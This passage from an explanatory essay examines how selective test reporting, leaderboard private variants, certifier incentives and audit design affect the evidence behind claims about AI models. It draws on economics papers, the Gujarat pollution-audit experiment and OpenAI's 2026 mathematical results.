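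When the regulator has three options, the developer's best grouping can combine high scores with low ones and leave out some scores in between. Titova and Zhang take an example from a 2016 paper by Gentzkow and Kamenica, adapted here to AI models. The regulator bans models with an expected score below 33, allows limited release between 33 and 67, and allows full release above that. Limited release is worth 1 to the developer and full release 3. The developer does best by grouping scores above 44 with scores between 17 and 23, so that the regulator can't tell them apart and allows full release for them all. Full releases rise from 33% of models to about 63%. Some models that the regulator would ban if it knew their scores get a full release, while better ones, between 23 and 44, get only a limited one. A test with a blind spot that lets a few bad models pass would produce this grouping. The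 developer doesn't have to commit to the grouping in advance, because no developer would do better by revealing its score. With more than two options that condition can fail, and the developer may then do worse than it would with commitment.

### When the developer can rerun the test in private

Titova and Zhang show that, in the case with only safe and unsafe models, the 60% rate is possible again without commitment if chance decides what evidence each developer holds, as it does with a noisy test. A developer whose unsafe model happens to pass will show the result, while one whose model fails has no pass to show. But the developer whose model failed can run the test again without disclosing the first result.

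In Arieli and Stewart's model, the developer designs its own tests, runs some number of them that the regulator doesn't know, and shows whichever results it likes. Each result it shows comes with the test's design, so the regulator can judge how strict the test was, but she can't see how many other results there were. Arieli and Stewart prove that the developer can still do as well as it would with full commitment. Their proof requires that the developer can always run at least one test. It also requires that the regulator can respond to unexpected disclosures in a way that leaves the developer no better off than it would otherwise be. She can always do this if the developer's preferences don't depend on whether the AI model is safe.

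The developer makes up for the regulator's suspicion by using a stricter test. In the example with a 30% prior and a 50% threshold, suppose everyone knows that the developer runs its test 20 times and shows a pass if it gets one. For 3/7 of unsafe models to pass at least once, each run must pass only 2.8% of unsafe models. Someone who thought the test had been run once would conclude that a model that passed was 94% likely to be safe. The regulator allows for the hidden runs and concludes that it is 50% likely to be safe, which is the threshold the developer was aiming for.

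Arieli and Stewart's own example uses a 50% prior, a 75% threshold and a random number of runs. If the developer has a 50% chance after each run of being able to run the test again, it chooses a test that unsafe models pass 20% of the time, compared with 33% if it could run only one. The approval rate is two-thirds in both cases, again the prior divided by the threshold.

This result can fail if the developer might be unable to run any test. Suppose the chance of that is 10%. The regulator has to reject silent developers, because otherwise those with bad results would stay silent too. She therefore rejects some safe models that nobody could test, and approvals in the first example fall from 60% to 54%. Arieli and Stewart show that the full-commitment outcome survives a small chance of this kind only if it already involved rejecting some models of every type. In this example, it involved approving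 every safe model.

The model also assumes that the regulator knows how many runs to expect on average, but most readers of a published result have little idea.

### One pass out of twenty

Consider again the test that a safe model passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time, so that a pass moves a regulator from 50% to about 95%. Suppose the developer ran 20 such tests and published one pass. An unsafe model fails all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it passes at least one 64% of the time. A safe model is practically certain to pass at least one. The correct posterior is therefore

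P(safe | at least one pass) = (1 × 0.50) / (1 × 0.50 + 0.64 × 0.50) ≈ 0.61

| Tests run, one pass published | Chance that an unsafe model has a pass to show | Correct posterior that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 10% | 91% |
| 5 | 23% | 82% |
| 10 | 40% | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 61% |
| 50 | 92% | 52% |

The calculation assumes that all the tests have the same pass rates and that, for a given model, the results are independent. If the tests were so similar that a model failing one would fail them all, running extra tests without reporting them would do no harm, and the probability that the model is safe would stay at 95%. Real tests partly overlap, so the correct figure usually lies between 61% and 95%. The calculation also assumes that the developer publishes a pass whenever it has one, and that the regulator knows there were 20 tests. If she thinks there was only one,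 she will put the probability that the model is safe at 95% when it should be 61%. Of 100 models with such a report, she would expect 5 to be unsafe, but about 39 would be.

The 19 missing results contain nearly all the information about whether the model is safe. A safe model would pass about 18 of the 20 tests and an unsafe one about 1, so the full list would leave almost no doubt.

Selective reporting also hurts careful developers. If half of all developers run one test, half run 20, and the regulator can't tell which is which, a published pass should raise her confidence in the claim to only 73%. A pass from a developer that ran only one test justifies 95% confidence, but that developer has no way to get credit for the stronger evidence.

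A developer that wants to show that its model lacks a dangerous skill would instead publish the lowest of its 20 scores.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, and companies advertise their rank. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels, and that the site let them publish one variant's score and keep the rest private. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total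 was 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

Each score is an estimate with some error. A company that picks the highest of several scores tends to pick a variant that was lucky as well as good, so the published score is too high on average. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different labels. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

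Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error on the two identical entries overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but choosing the better of two noisy scores still biases the result upward. The margins were about 20 points each way. If they were 95% margins and the errors were independent, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high on average.

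Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in after release. Singh and colleagues had published a simulation with much larger effects, but their figures conflict. A summary gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena objected that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. The simulation is weak evidence of the effect's size.

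The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues wrote that Arena had an unstated policy that favored a few companies. Arena answered that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. Both had something at stake, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its product.

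New votes correct for luck in private testing, because that luck doesn't affect what later visitors think of the model. They don't correct for a variant that pleases Arena's visitors more than the other variants do but is no better at anything else. Arena thinks it is good that companies can find the variant people like best. Whether a customer should agree depends on whether she wants what Arena's visitors want. Singh and colleagues also trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. As Arena data rose from none to 70% of the training data, the share of contests won on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

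Llama 4 was a worse case because its high leaderboard score, though accurate, came from a version that the public couldn't use. As the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote in April 2025, Meta released a different model.

The operator has since changed some of its rules. In a September 2025 policy, published under its earlier name, LMArena (2025), it states explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants before release. The site marks a score as preliminary if it includes votes from before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. The operator also keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods. Under the policy, it still sends private results only to the provider and sets no fixed limit on the number of variants. Readers can now tell when a score may partly reflect luck, but they still can't tell how many variants the company tried.

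### Registering tests and publishing every run

Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance so that they can't quietly drop the ones that fail. An AI developer could do the same by announcing which test it will run, how many times, and what counts as a pass. The reader can go back to 95% if the developer registers one test and passes it, but has reason to suspect a failure if the developer never reports the result.

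Registration works less well for AI than for medicine, because an AI test is often software that a company can run in private as often as it likes. A developer could try 20 tests, then register the one its model passed and run it again for the record. A drug company can't rehearse a trial with hundreds of patients so easily. Readers learn more from registration if the developer couldn't rehearse, either because an outsider held the questions or because the developer registered the test before training the model.

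Another remedy is to make developers publish every run. Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each provider can test at once, perhaps to three. A leaderboard operator can enforce such a rule because it holds all the scores. Inside a company, someone has to decide what counts as a run. Engineers test a model repeatedly while they train it, and some tests crash or have bugs, so a developer that wants to hide a bad result can find a technical reason to exclude it.

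Even with perfect enforcement, the developer chooses the test. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who gathers information in secret and then faces limits on what she can claim about it. If the law forces her to reveal everything she has learned, she does exactly as well as with full commitment, because the duty to disclose provides the commitment she would otherwise lack. In the first example, the developer picks the lenient test, publishes the result as the law requires, and gets 60% of models approved, half of them unsafe.

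Such a duty therefore helps some readers more than others. A regulator who already allows for hidden runs, like the one in Arieli and Stewart's model, may approve the same share of models with or without the duty, but a customer who would have taken one pass out of 20 runs at face value avoids a serious mistake.

### Letting the audience choose which claims it checks

Escudé also finds that an audience does best if it checks only claims of conclusive good news and gives no credit to weaker claims.

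A developer has no incentive to gather stronger evidence than it can get certified. Suppose an auditor certifies only that the evidence makes a model "at least 50% likely to be safe". A developer with stronger evidence gets the same certificate, so developers run tests that just reach 50%, and readers correctly treat the certificate as meaning only 50%. Escudé gives an example in which the prior probability is one third and the sender would gain most from evidence that raised that probability to 80%. If only a 50% certificate is available, she can't get the stronger evidence certified, so she doesn't collect it, even though both sides would have preferred it.

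If the audience is persuaded only by proof that a model is safe, the developer needs that proof to win approval. It therefore picks the test most likely to produce it, which is one that reveals whether the model is safe. In the first example, the regulator would then approve 30% of models, all of them safe, compared with 60% under the lenient test, half of them unsafe.

This rule is difficult to apply to AI because hardly any test can prove that a model is safe. If none can, the rule amounts to rejecting everything. A regulator could instead credit only the strongest evidence developers can produce, but then developers would have some influence over what evidence is possible. She would also have to reject evidence that was good enough for her own purposes, which is as hard as maintaining a reputation for holding to a 90% threshold.

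The existence of a certificate can hurt a developer. In another of Escudé's examples, the audience thinks a model is 50% likely to be safe. That belief is enough for limited approval, which is worth 2 to the developer; full approval is worth 3. When nobody can verify anything, the developer learns nothing, says nothing and receives 2. If a certificate becomes available for models that are at least 90% likely to be safe, the audience expects the developer to try for it and takes silence to mean that it tried and failed. The developer therefore has to try. It succeeds five times in nine and gets 5/3 on average, less than the 2 it received without the certificate.

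### Inspection after disclosure

After reading what a developer has published, an audience may be able to investigate the AI model for themselves. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) analyzes a sender who commits to a public test and pays more for a more informative one. Each audience member sees the result and decides whether to pay for an inspection that reveals the truth.

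Inspection can hurt the developer by leading customers to reject an unsafe model they would have accepted, or help it by leading them to accept a safe model they would have rejected. The first effect matters more if public testing costs the developer little. Once inspection becomes cheap enough, the developer switches to a stricter test so that there are fewer unsafe models for customers to expose. In a version where public testing is free and customers accept a model they think is at least 50% likely to be safe, the threat of cheap inspection can raise their belief that it is safe after a favorable result from 50% to about 71%.

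If public testing is expensive, cheaper inspection can have the opposite effect. Suppose 30% of models are safe and an informative public test costs the developer about 14% of what full acceptance would be worth. Customers' inspection costs range from zero to about 70% of the loss from a wrong decision. The developer runs the test, 42% of customers inspect on average, and 82% end up knowing for certain whether the model is safe. If the highest inspection cost falls to 50% of that loss, the developer stops testing in public. The share of customers who inspect rises to 60%, but only they know for certain whether the model is safe. The developer is worse off, and so are customers on average.

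Lukyanov and Safaryan contrast this with earlier work by Matysková and Montes, in which cheaper checking doesn't harm the audience when the decision is yes or no. In that earlier model, disclosure costs the sender nothing and the audience can buy any kind of information. AI developers pay to disclose, so the possible harm from cheaper checking deserves attention. But Lukyanov and Safaryan's model assumes an inspection that always reveals the truth, which is far better than anything now available for AI, and the loss occurs only for some combinations of costs. A government that subsidizes inspections should at least watch whether developers start to publish less.

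If one customer's inspection findings may reach the others, each has less reason to pay for an inspection. Lukyanov and Safaryan find cases in which cheaper inspection leads the developer to disclose less, while a small chance that findings are shared leads it to disclose more. Wider sharing can also leave customers less informed overall but better off, because they spend less on inspections.

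## What an independent certifier adds, and who pays it

Customers who each pay for their own inspection repeat one another's work. An independent certifier can examine a model once, with access that few customers could negotiate, and give everyone the result. This gives people evidence for claims they couldn't check themselves. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the certifier makes mistakes and whether it reports honestly.

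### A pass from a certifier that may be lenient

Take again the regulator who starts at 50% and the test that safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 5%. Suppose a certifier ran it, and she thinks there is a probability λ (lambda) that this certifier is lenient and passes every model. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then

[0.90(1 − λ) + λ] / [0.05(1 − λ) + λ]

| Chance that the certifier is lenient (λ) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Regulator's belief that the model is safe |
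|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 95% |
| 5% | 9.3 | 90% |
| 10% | 6.3 | 86% |
| 25% | 3.2 | 76% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

Even a 5% chance that the certifier is lenient halves the likelihood ratio, because unsafe models so rarely pass a strict certifier that leniency accounts for about half of their passes.

A better test doesn't solve this problem. If a strict certifier never made a mistake, the ratio would be 1/λ, so a regulator who sees a 10% chance of leniency should never treat a pass as stronger evidence than 10 to 1. To go from 50% to 90% confidence, she can tolerate about a 5% chance of leniency with the ordinary test and only 11% with a perfect one.

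A failure is 9.5 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one, whatever λ is, because only a strict certifier ever fails a model. If half of all models are safe, a strict certifier passes a little under half of all the models it tests. A regulator who began with a 10% suspicion that the certifier is lenient should therefore raise it to 82% after five passes in a row, and drop it altogether after one published failure. But an unbroken run of passes is much weaker evidence of leniency if developers submit only their best models, or if the certifier has agreed not to publish failures.

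### Why a monopoly certifier reveals so little

An honest and accurate certifier can still reveal almost nothing. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied certifiers that discover a seller's quality and then choose how much to reveal to buyers. He showed that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

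In the simplest case, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each seller knows its own quality, buyers pay whatever quality they expect, and the certifier can measure quality for free and charges a flat fee F. If the certifier publishes exact scores, the fee works like the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model, so only sellers with quality above 2F pay it. The certifier's revenue, averaged over all sellers, is F(1 − 2F). Revenue is highest, at 1/8, when F is 1/4 and half the sellers pay.

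Now suppose the certifier reveals only that a seller's quality is at least s. Buyers pay (1 + s)/2 for a certified product, the average quality between s and 1, and s/2 for an uncertified one. The difference is

(1 + s)/2 − s/2 = 1/2

The standard has dropped out. The certifier can charge 1/2 however strict it is, so a stricter standard only turns away paying customers.

| Standard (s) | Price with certificate | Price without | Highest fee | Share of sellers that pay | Certifier's revenue |
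|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |

In the last row every seller pays, and buyers learn nothing from the certificate. They value a certified product at 1/2, the same as they would value any product if there were no certifier. The certifier collects everything the sellers receive, which is four times what it could earn from exact scores. Sellers would all be better off if they refused together, but if only one refuses, buyers assume its product is the worst in the market and pay nothing for it.

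If every seller is certified, buyers have no obvious reason to think so badly of an uncertified one. The certifier can give them a reason by setting a very low minimum standard. If it rejects quality below 0.01, a few sellers remain uncertified, and buyers are right to value them at almost nothing.

The scheme depends on buyers expecting sellers to be certified. If they expect no seller to have a certificate, an uncertified product sells for 1/2, and proof that its quality exceeds 0.01 adds hardly anything to the price, so no seller would pay a fee close to 1/2. A certifier that sets low standards for AI models therefore has a strong interest in persuading customers that every serious developer has its certificate.

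Quesada and Peyrache point out in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission* that the certifier in Lizzeri's model can't raise total surplus when buyers are risk-neutral. In the example above, every product sells anyway, so the certifier only moves money from sellers to itself. Information is worth more when some products should stay off the market, for example when a regulator is deciding whether to block a model.

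In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) consider sellers who give up more by selling when their product is good. They find that a profit-maximizing certifier ensures that only some sellers learn their quality. As in Dye's model, sellers with bad results can then hide among those with no results. They also show that a regulator who wanted the market to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test than the certifier would, because more sellers would take it.

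### Competing certifiers and shopping for ratings

Competition can undermine the monopolist's scheme. Suppose one certifier charges 1/2 for a bare certificate and a rival offers exact scores for 0.1. A seller with quality 0.9 keeps 0.8 after paying the rival, but nothing if it stays. As the best sellers leave, the bare certificate loses value and others follow. Lizzeri found that competition can lead to full revelation, though it need not. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) models credit rating agencies. In that model, the leading certifier sets a high standard and its follower a minimal one, and buyers learn something from which certifier a seller used.

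When there are several certifiers, a seller can also shop for the best rating. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that every rating agency is honest, but that the seller collects several ratings and publishes the best, which investors take at face value. How far the published rating is inflated depends on how much the agencies disagree. If two agencies' scores each have a typical error of 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the better score is about 1 point too high on average. If the typical error is 10 points, the better score is nearly 6 points too high, and the best of three is more than 8 too high. Shopping therefore does much more harm with complex products, on which agencies disagree more, than with simple ones. AI models are closer to the complex end. Two competent evaluators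 can get quite different scores from the same model because each uses its own harness (the software, tools and settings through which the model takes a test).

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models agencies that can also inflate ratings. An agency weighs the fee it earns now against the future business it loses if the product fails and the inflated rating is exposed. As a rough illustration, if the fee is 1, the future business is worth 15 and the chance of exposure is 10%, an inflated rating costs the agency 1.5 on average. That is more than the fee, so the agency stays honest. If a competitor takes half of the future business, the expected cost falls to 0.75 and inflating the rating becomes profitable. Bolton and his coauthors concluded that competition can make the market less efficient because it makes it easier to shop for ratings.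 They also concluded that agencies inflate more in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to damage an agency's reputation.

Some evidence suggests that a certifier's judgment is affected more when it can make more money by pleasing the companies it rates. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

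### Coarse grades that draw in more developers

Lizzeri's monopolist uses a coarse grade to make money, but a certifier that only wants to inform the public may choose one too. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) argues that coarse grades encourage sellers to take part, so the public can end up knowing more.

Suppose certification costs each developer 0.2 in money and staff time, with quality again spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the certifier publishes exact scores, developers below 0.4 stay away, as in Verrecchia's model. Suppose it instead publishes exact scores only above 0.5 and gives everyone between 0.2 and 0.5 the grade "satisfactory". That grade is worth 0.35, the average quality in that range, or 0.15 after the cost. Staying silent is worth only 0.1, so everyone above 0.2 takes part, and participation rises from 60% to 80%. The audience no longer sees exact scores between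 0.4 and 0.5, but it can now distinguish developers between 0.2 and 0.4 from those below 0.2. The average squared error of its estimates falls by almost half.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's examples fit this pattern. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, which is mandatory for large appliances, gives the exact consumption. Companies have to take part in a mandatory scheme, so its designers have less reason to attract them by withholding detail.

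A reader can't tell from a coarse grade on an AI model alone which motive produced it. It helps to know how many developers fail to get the certificate and what the certifier charges. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are also coarse, but they grade the confidence an audit gives, so a high level wouldn't mean that the model is safe.

### Separating who pays from who chooses

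Stahl and Strausz (2017) compare certificates that sellers buy with certificates that buyers buy. If a seller could have bought a certificate and didn't, a buyer can infer that it has something to hide. She learns nothing about the product from a missing certificate if ordering it was up to a buyer. Certifiers that work for buyers also have a reason to obstruct transparency, presumably because a buyer who can already judge a product won't pay for help. Both points favor charging the developer. But a developer that pays the certifier usually chooses it too, and will prefer a lenient one.

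An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat separated the two. Since 1996, the state has required many of its most polluting factories to hire an auditor, who takes readings at the plant in three seasons and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules for private audit firms already included safeguards: audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to audit. Even so, Duflo and colleagues found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

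For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random, and the auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

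Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, while the colleges found that 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

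These figures show how much an audit was worth as evidence. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, a reported reading within the limit was correct about 66% of the time under the old rules, only slightly better than the 56% of readings that really were within it. Under the new rules it was correct about 92% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a favorable reading rose from about 1.5 to about 7.

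In the second year, fifteen firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants where it had been randomly assigned than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This pattern matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the estimated drop depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants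 under the old rules. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. The new guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that plants now pay a fixed price and software picks the auditor. It also reports that the experiment cut "air and water pollutants" by 28%, which overstates the effect on air pollution, since the original paper found no significant effect there.

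### How far Gujarat's lesson applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested their reforms as a package, so they couldn't tell how much each part contributed. The best clue is that auditors working under the new rules began reporting noticeably higher pollution just when they started being paid for accuracy, though the researchers didn't randomize the timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher pay without checks would raise auditors' incomes without making their reports more accurate. Even with checks, auditors hoping to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency unless they were assigned at random.

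Random assignment of auditors is hard to copy in AI. Gujarat had 42 private audit firms in the first year, all doing roughly the same job. Only a handful of organizations can test the most capable AI models, and some specialize, as SecureBio does in biological risk, so a random draw could assign evaluators to tests outside their expertise. With so few evaluators, each developer would also soon have dealt with all of them. Duflo and colleagues expected such difficulties and suggested longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. They also thought reputation might work better in a market with few auditors, but added that recent American experience shows it isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

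An auditor's reputation can also be misused. A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), found that some Gujarati auditors did good work even under the old rules. The economists suspect that these auditors survived by letting selected clients benefit from their reputation, and that those clients' plants then received fewer costly penalties. The evidence is only suggestive, but an AI developer might likewise hire a respected evaluator for one favorable report, hoping that regulators will look less closely at everything else.

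Repeat checks need a quantity that two people can measure in the same way. In Gujarat the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks, and compared the results with a legal limit. An AI evaluator and a checker may test different versions of a model, use different harnesses and differ in elicitation (how hard they try to get the model's best performance), so they can disagree even if both are honest. Paying evaluators for agreement could then lead them all to use the same weak test.

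Checks could still work for narrower claims. A second team can rerun a published test on a frozen copy of the model to see whether the score is the same. It can also look for a dangerous skill that the first team reported not finding. If it finds the skill, a regulator can fault the first team for missing it, even without an agreed scale of danger.

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more accurately when the plant could neither choose them nor withhold their fee. The payment arrangement is the part that transfers best to AI. Even if there are too few evaluators to assign at random, they could be paid from a common fund that developers are obliged to support. This might not lead developers to make safer models, since the Gujarat plants that reduced their pollution were the ones that had reason to fear severe penalties.

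### A simulated market for AI evaluations

Nobody has run a similar experiment on AI developers. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict real markets. Six developers compete over 40 monthly rounds for 51 groups of customers, while an evaluator publishes scores on 13 benchmarks and a regulator, investors and the press react. Fixed rules make all the decisions in some runs, while language models play the developers, investors and regulator in others.

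The study's main question was what happens when an evaluator hides its test questions. It measured the gap between a model's published score and how well the model serves the customers whose needs the benchmark best matches. When language models made the decisions (10 runs per condition), hiding all the tests shrank the gap on 10 benchmarks and widened it on three. When fixed rules made the decisions (50 runs per condition), hiding the tests shrank the gap on nine and widened it on four.

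The gap widens when the hidden questions reward skills that developers already have. For instance, the clinical benchmark mostly tests medical knowledge, but its hidden version gives more credit for general reasoning, where the simulated developers are stronger, so their scores rise without any added benefit to doctors. This pattern disappeared when the hidden questions rewarded exactly the same skills as the public ones.

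That result depends heavily on choices Dave and colleagues made by hand, including which skills each hidden test would reward. With a different opening set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. Counting only customers who care most about safety changes the direction for four of the 13. The simulation also models hiding a test mainly as changing which skills count. It doesn't directly model developers memorizing leaked questions, though tests are usually hidden to prevent that. The finding is still a useful warning that a secret test can measure something different from what its public version measured.

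The comparison on conflicts of interest is much smaller. It turns the evaluator into a company that charges developers for each submission, publishes their best score, and sells early information about what new benchmarks will reward. There were only two pairs of runs with language models in charge, against 30 runs with fixed rules. Market concentration fell in the two pairs and rose under fixed rules, but neither change is statistically established. The gap between scores and customer satisfaction widened in both pairs by about 0.01, on a scale where scores run to roughly 0.7. One developer gained about 8 percentage points of market share while spending a smaller part of its budget on safety, apparently because it was well placed to use the extra submissions. Two pairs are too few to settle even the direction of these effects. The simulated evaluator never changes a score in return for money,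 so the runs can't show what would happen if evaluators falsified results, as Gujarat's auditors did.

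## Which claims about an AI system can be checked

Even an honest, well-paid certifier can confirm only claims that a test could settle. A success that other people can repeat proves that a model has an ability, but failures can't prove that it lacks one, however many there are. Similarly, one successful attack proves that a safeguard filter can fail, but even a thousand unsuccessful attacks don't prove that the filter will always work.

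### What OpenAI's mathematical proofs establish

An AI system's ability should be easiest to demonstrate in mathematics, since an expert can check a proof without trusting its author. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, claiming solutions or progress on 372 open problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 127 of the solved problems, about a third, came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) later reported that about 42% of the main results had such code.

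OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a sign error was found to invalidate an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the three came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but he worries about those that no computer has checked, which are more than half.

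Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to confirm that it means the same as the English statement. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds that the code is not a faithful translation. In one lemma, for instance, the paper states a stronger estimate than the code proves. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn the method can't rely on the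 Lean check.

A correct formal proof can also establish less than its developer claims. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. It described this as part of one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. After a committee of physicists released the Lean code, Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had proved only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem explicitly excludes that form unless the solver also establishes further properties. Woit is scathing about the whole project, but other experts can check this objection by comparing the code with the published wording of the problem.

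None of these proofs establishes who or what did the work, because the Lean code would check equally well whoever had the idea. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland responded that readers should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. Some mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain highly specific questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. In the Navier–Stokes case, two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

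The computing time and human effort behind a result are just as hard to confirm. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's statement that most results followed one fixed procedure and took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. Exceptions included a result on the Riemann zeta function whose write-up people edited. OpenAI did not give the computing time for each problem. Engadget reports that OpenAI did not release its prompts either, although Mowshowitz quotes a line from one instructing the model to solve the problem even if it is "open".

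The three hours per success don't include failed attempts. OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026) noted that it claimed a cost below $2,000 for each but didn't say how often it had spent that much and failed. In October, OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 problems, which means the model made headway on about 9%. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each success took about 32 hours of computing rather than three. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed on, and Sutherland wants it to. The failures don't weaken the claim that the model can solve some open problems, but a mathematician could learn a lot from them about whether it could solve hers.

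### No failures in 3,000 trials

When a developer claims that something doesn't happen, the best it can usually offer is a limit on how often it happens. Suppose a safeguard fails on a fraction p of requests, and a tester sends n independent requests of the same kind. The chance that none of them gets through is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The tester wants the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible. By convention, this is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

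(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three in statistics implies that a system with no failures in 3,000 trials has a failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures in ten million uses of the kind tested.

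| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
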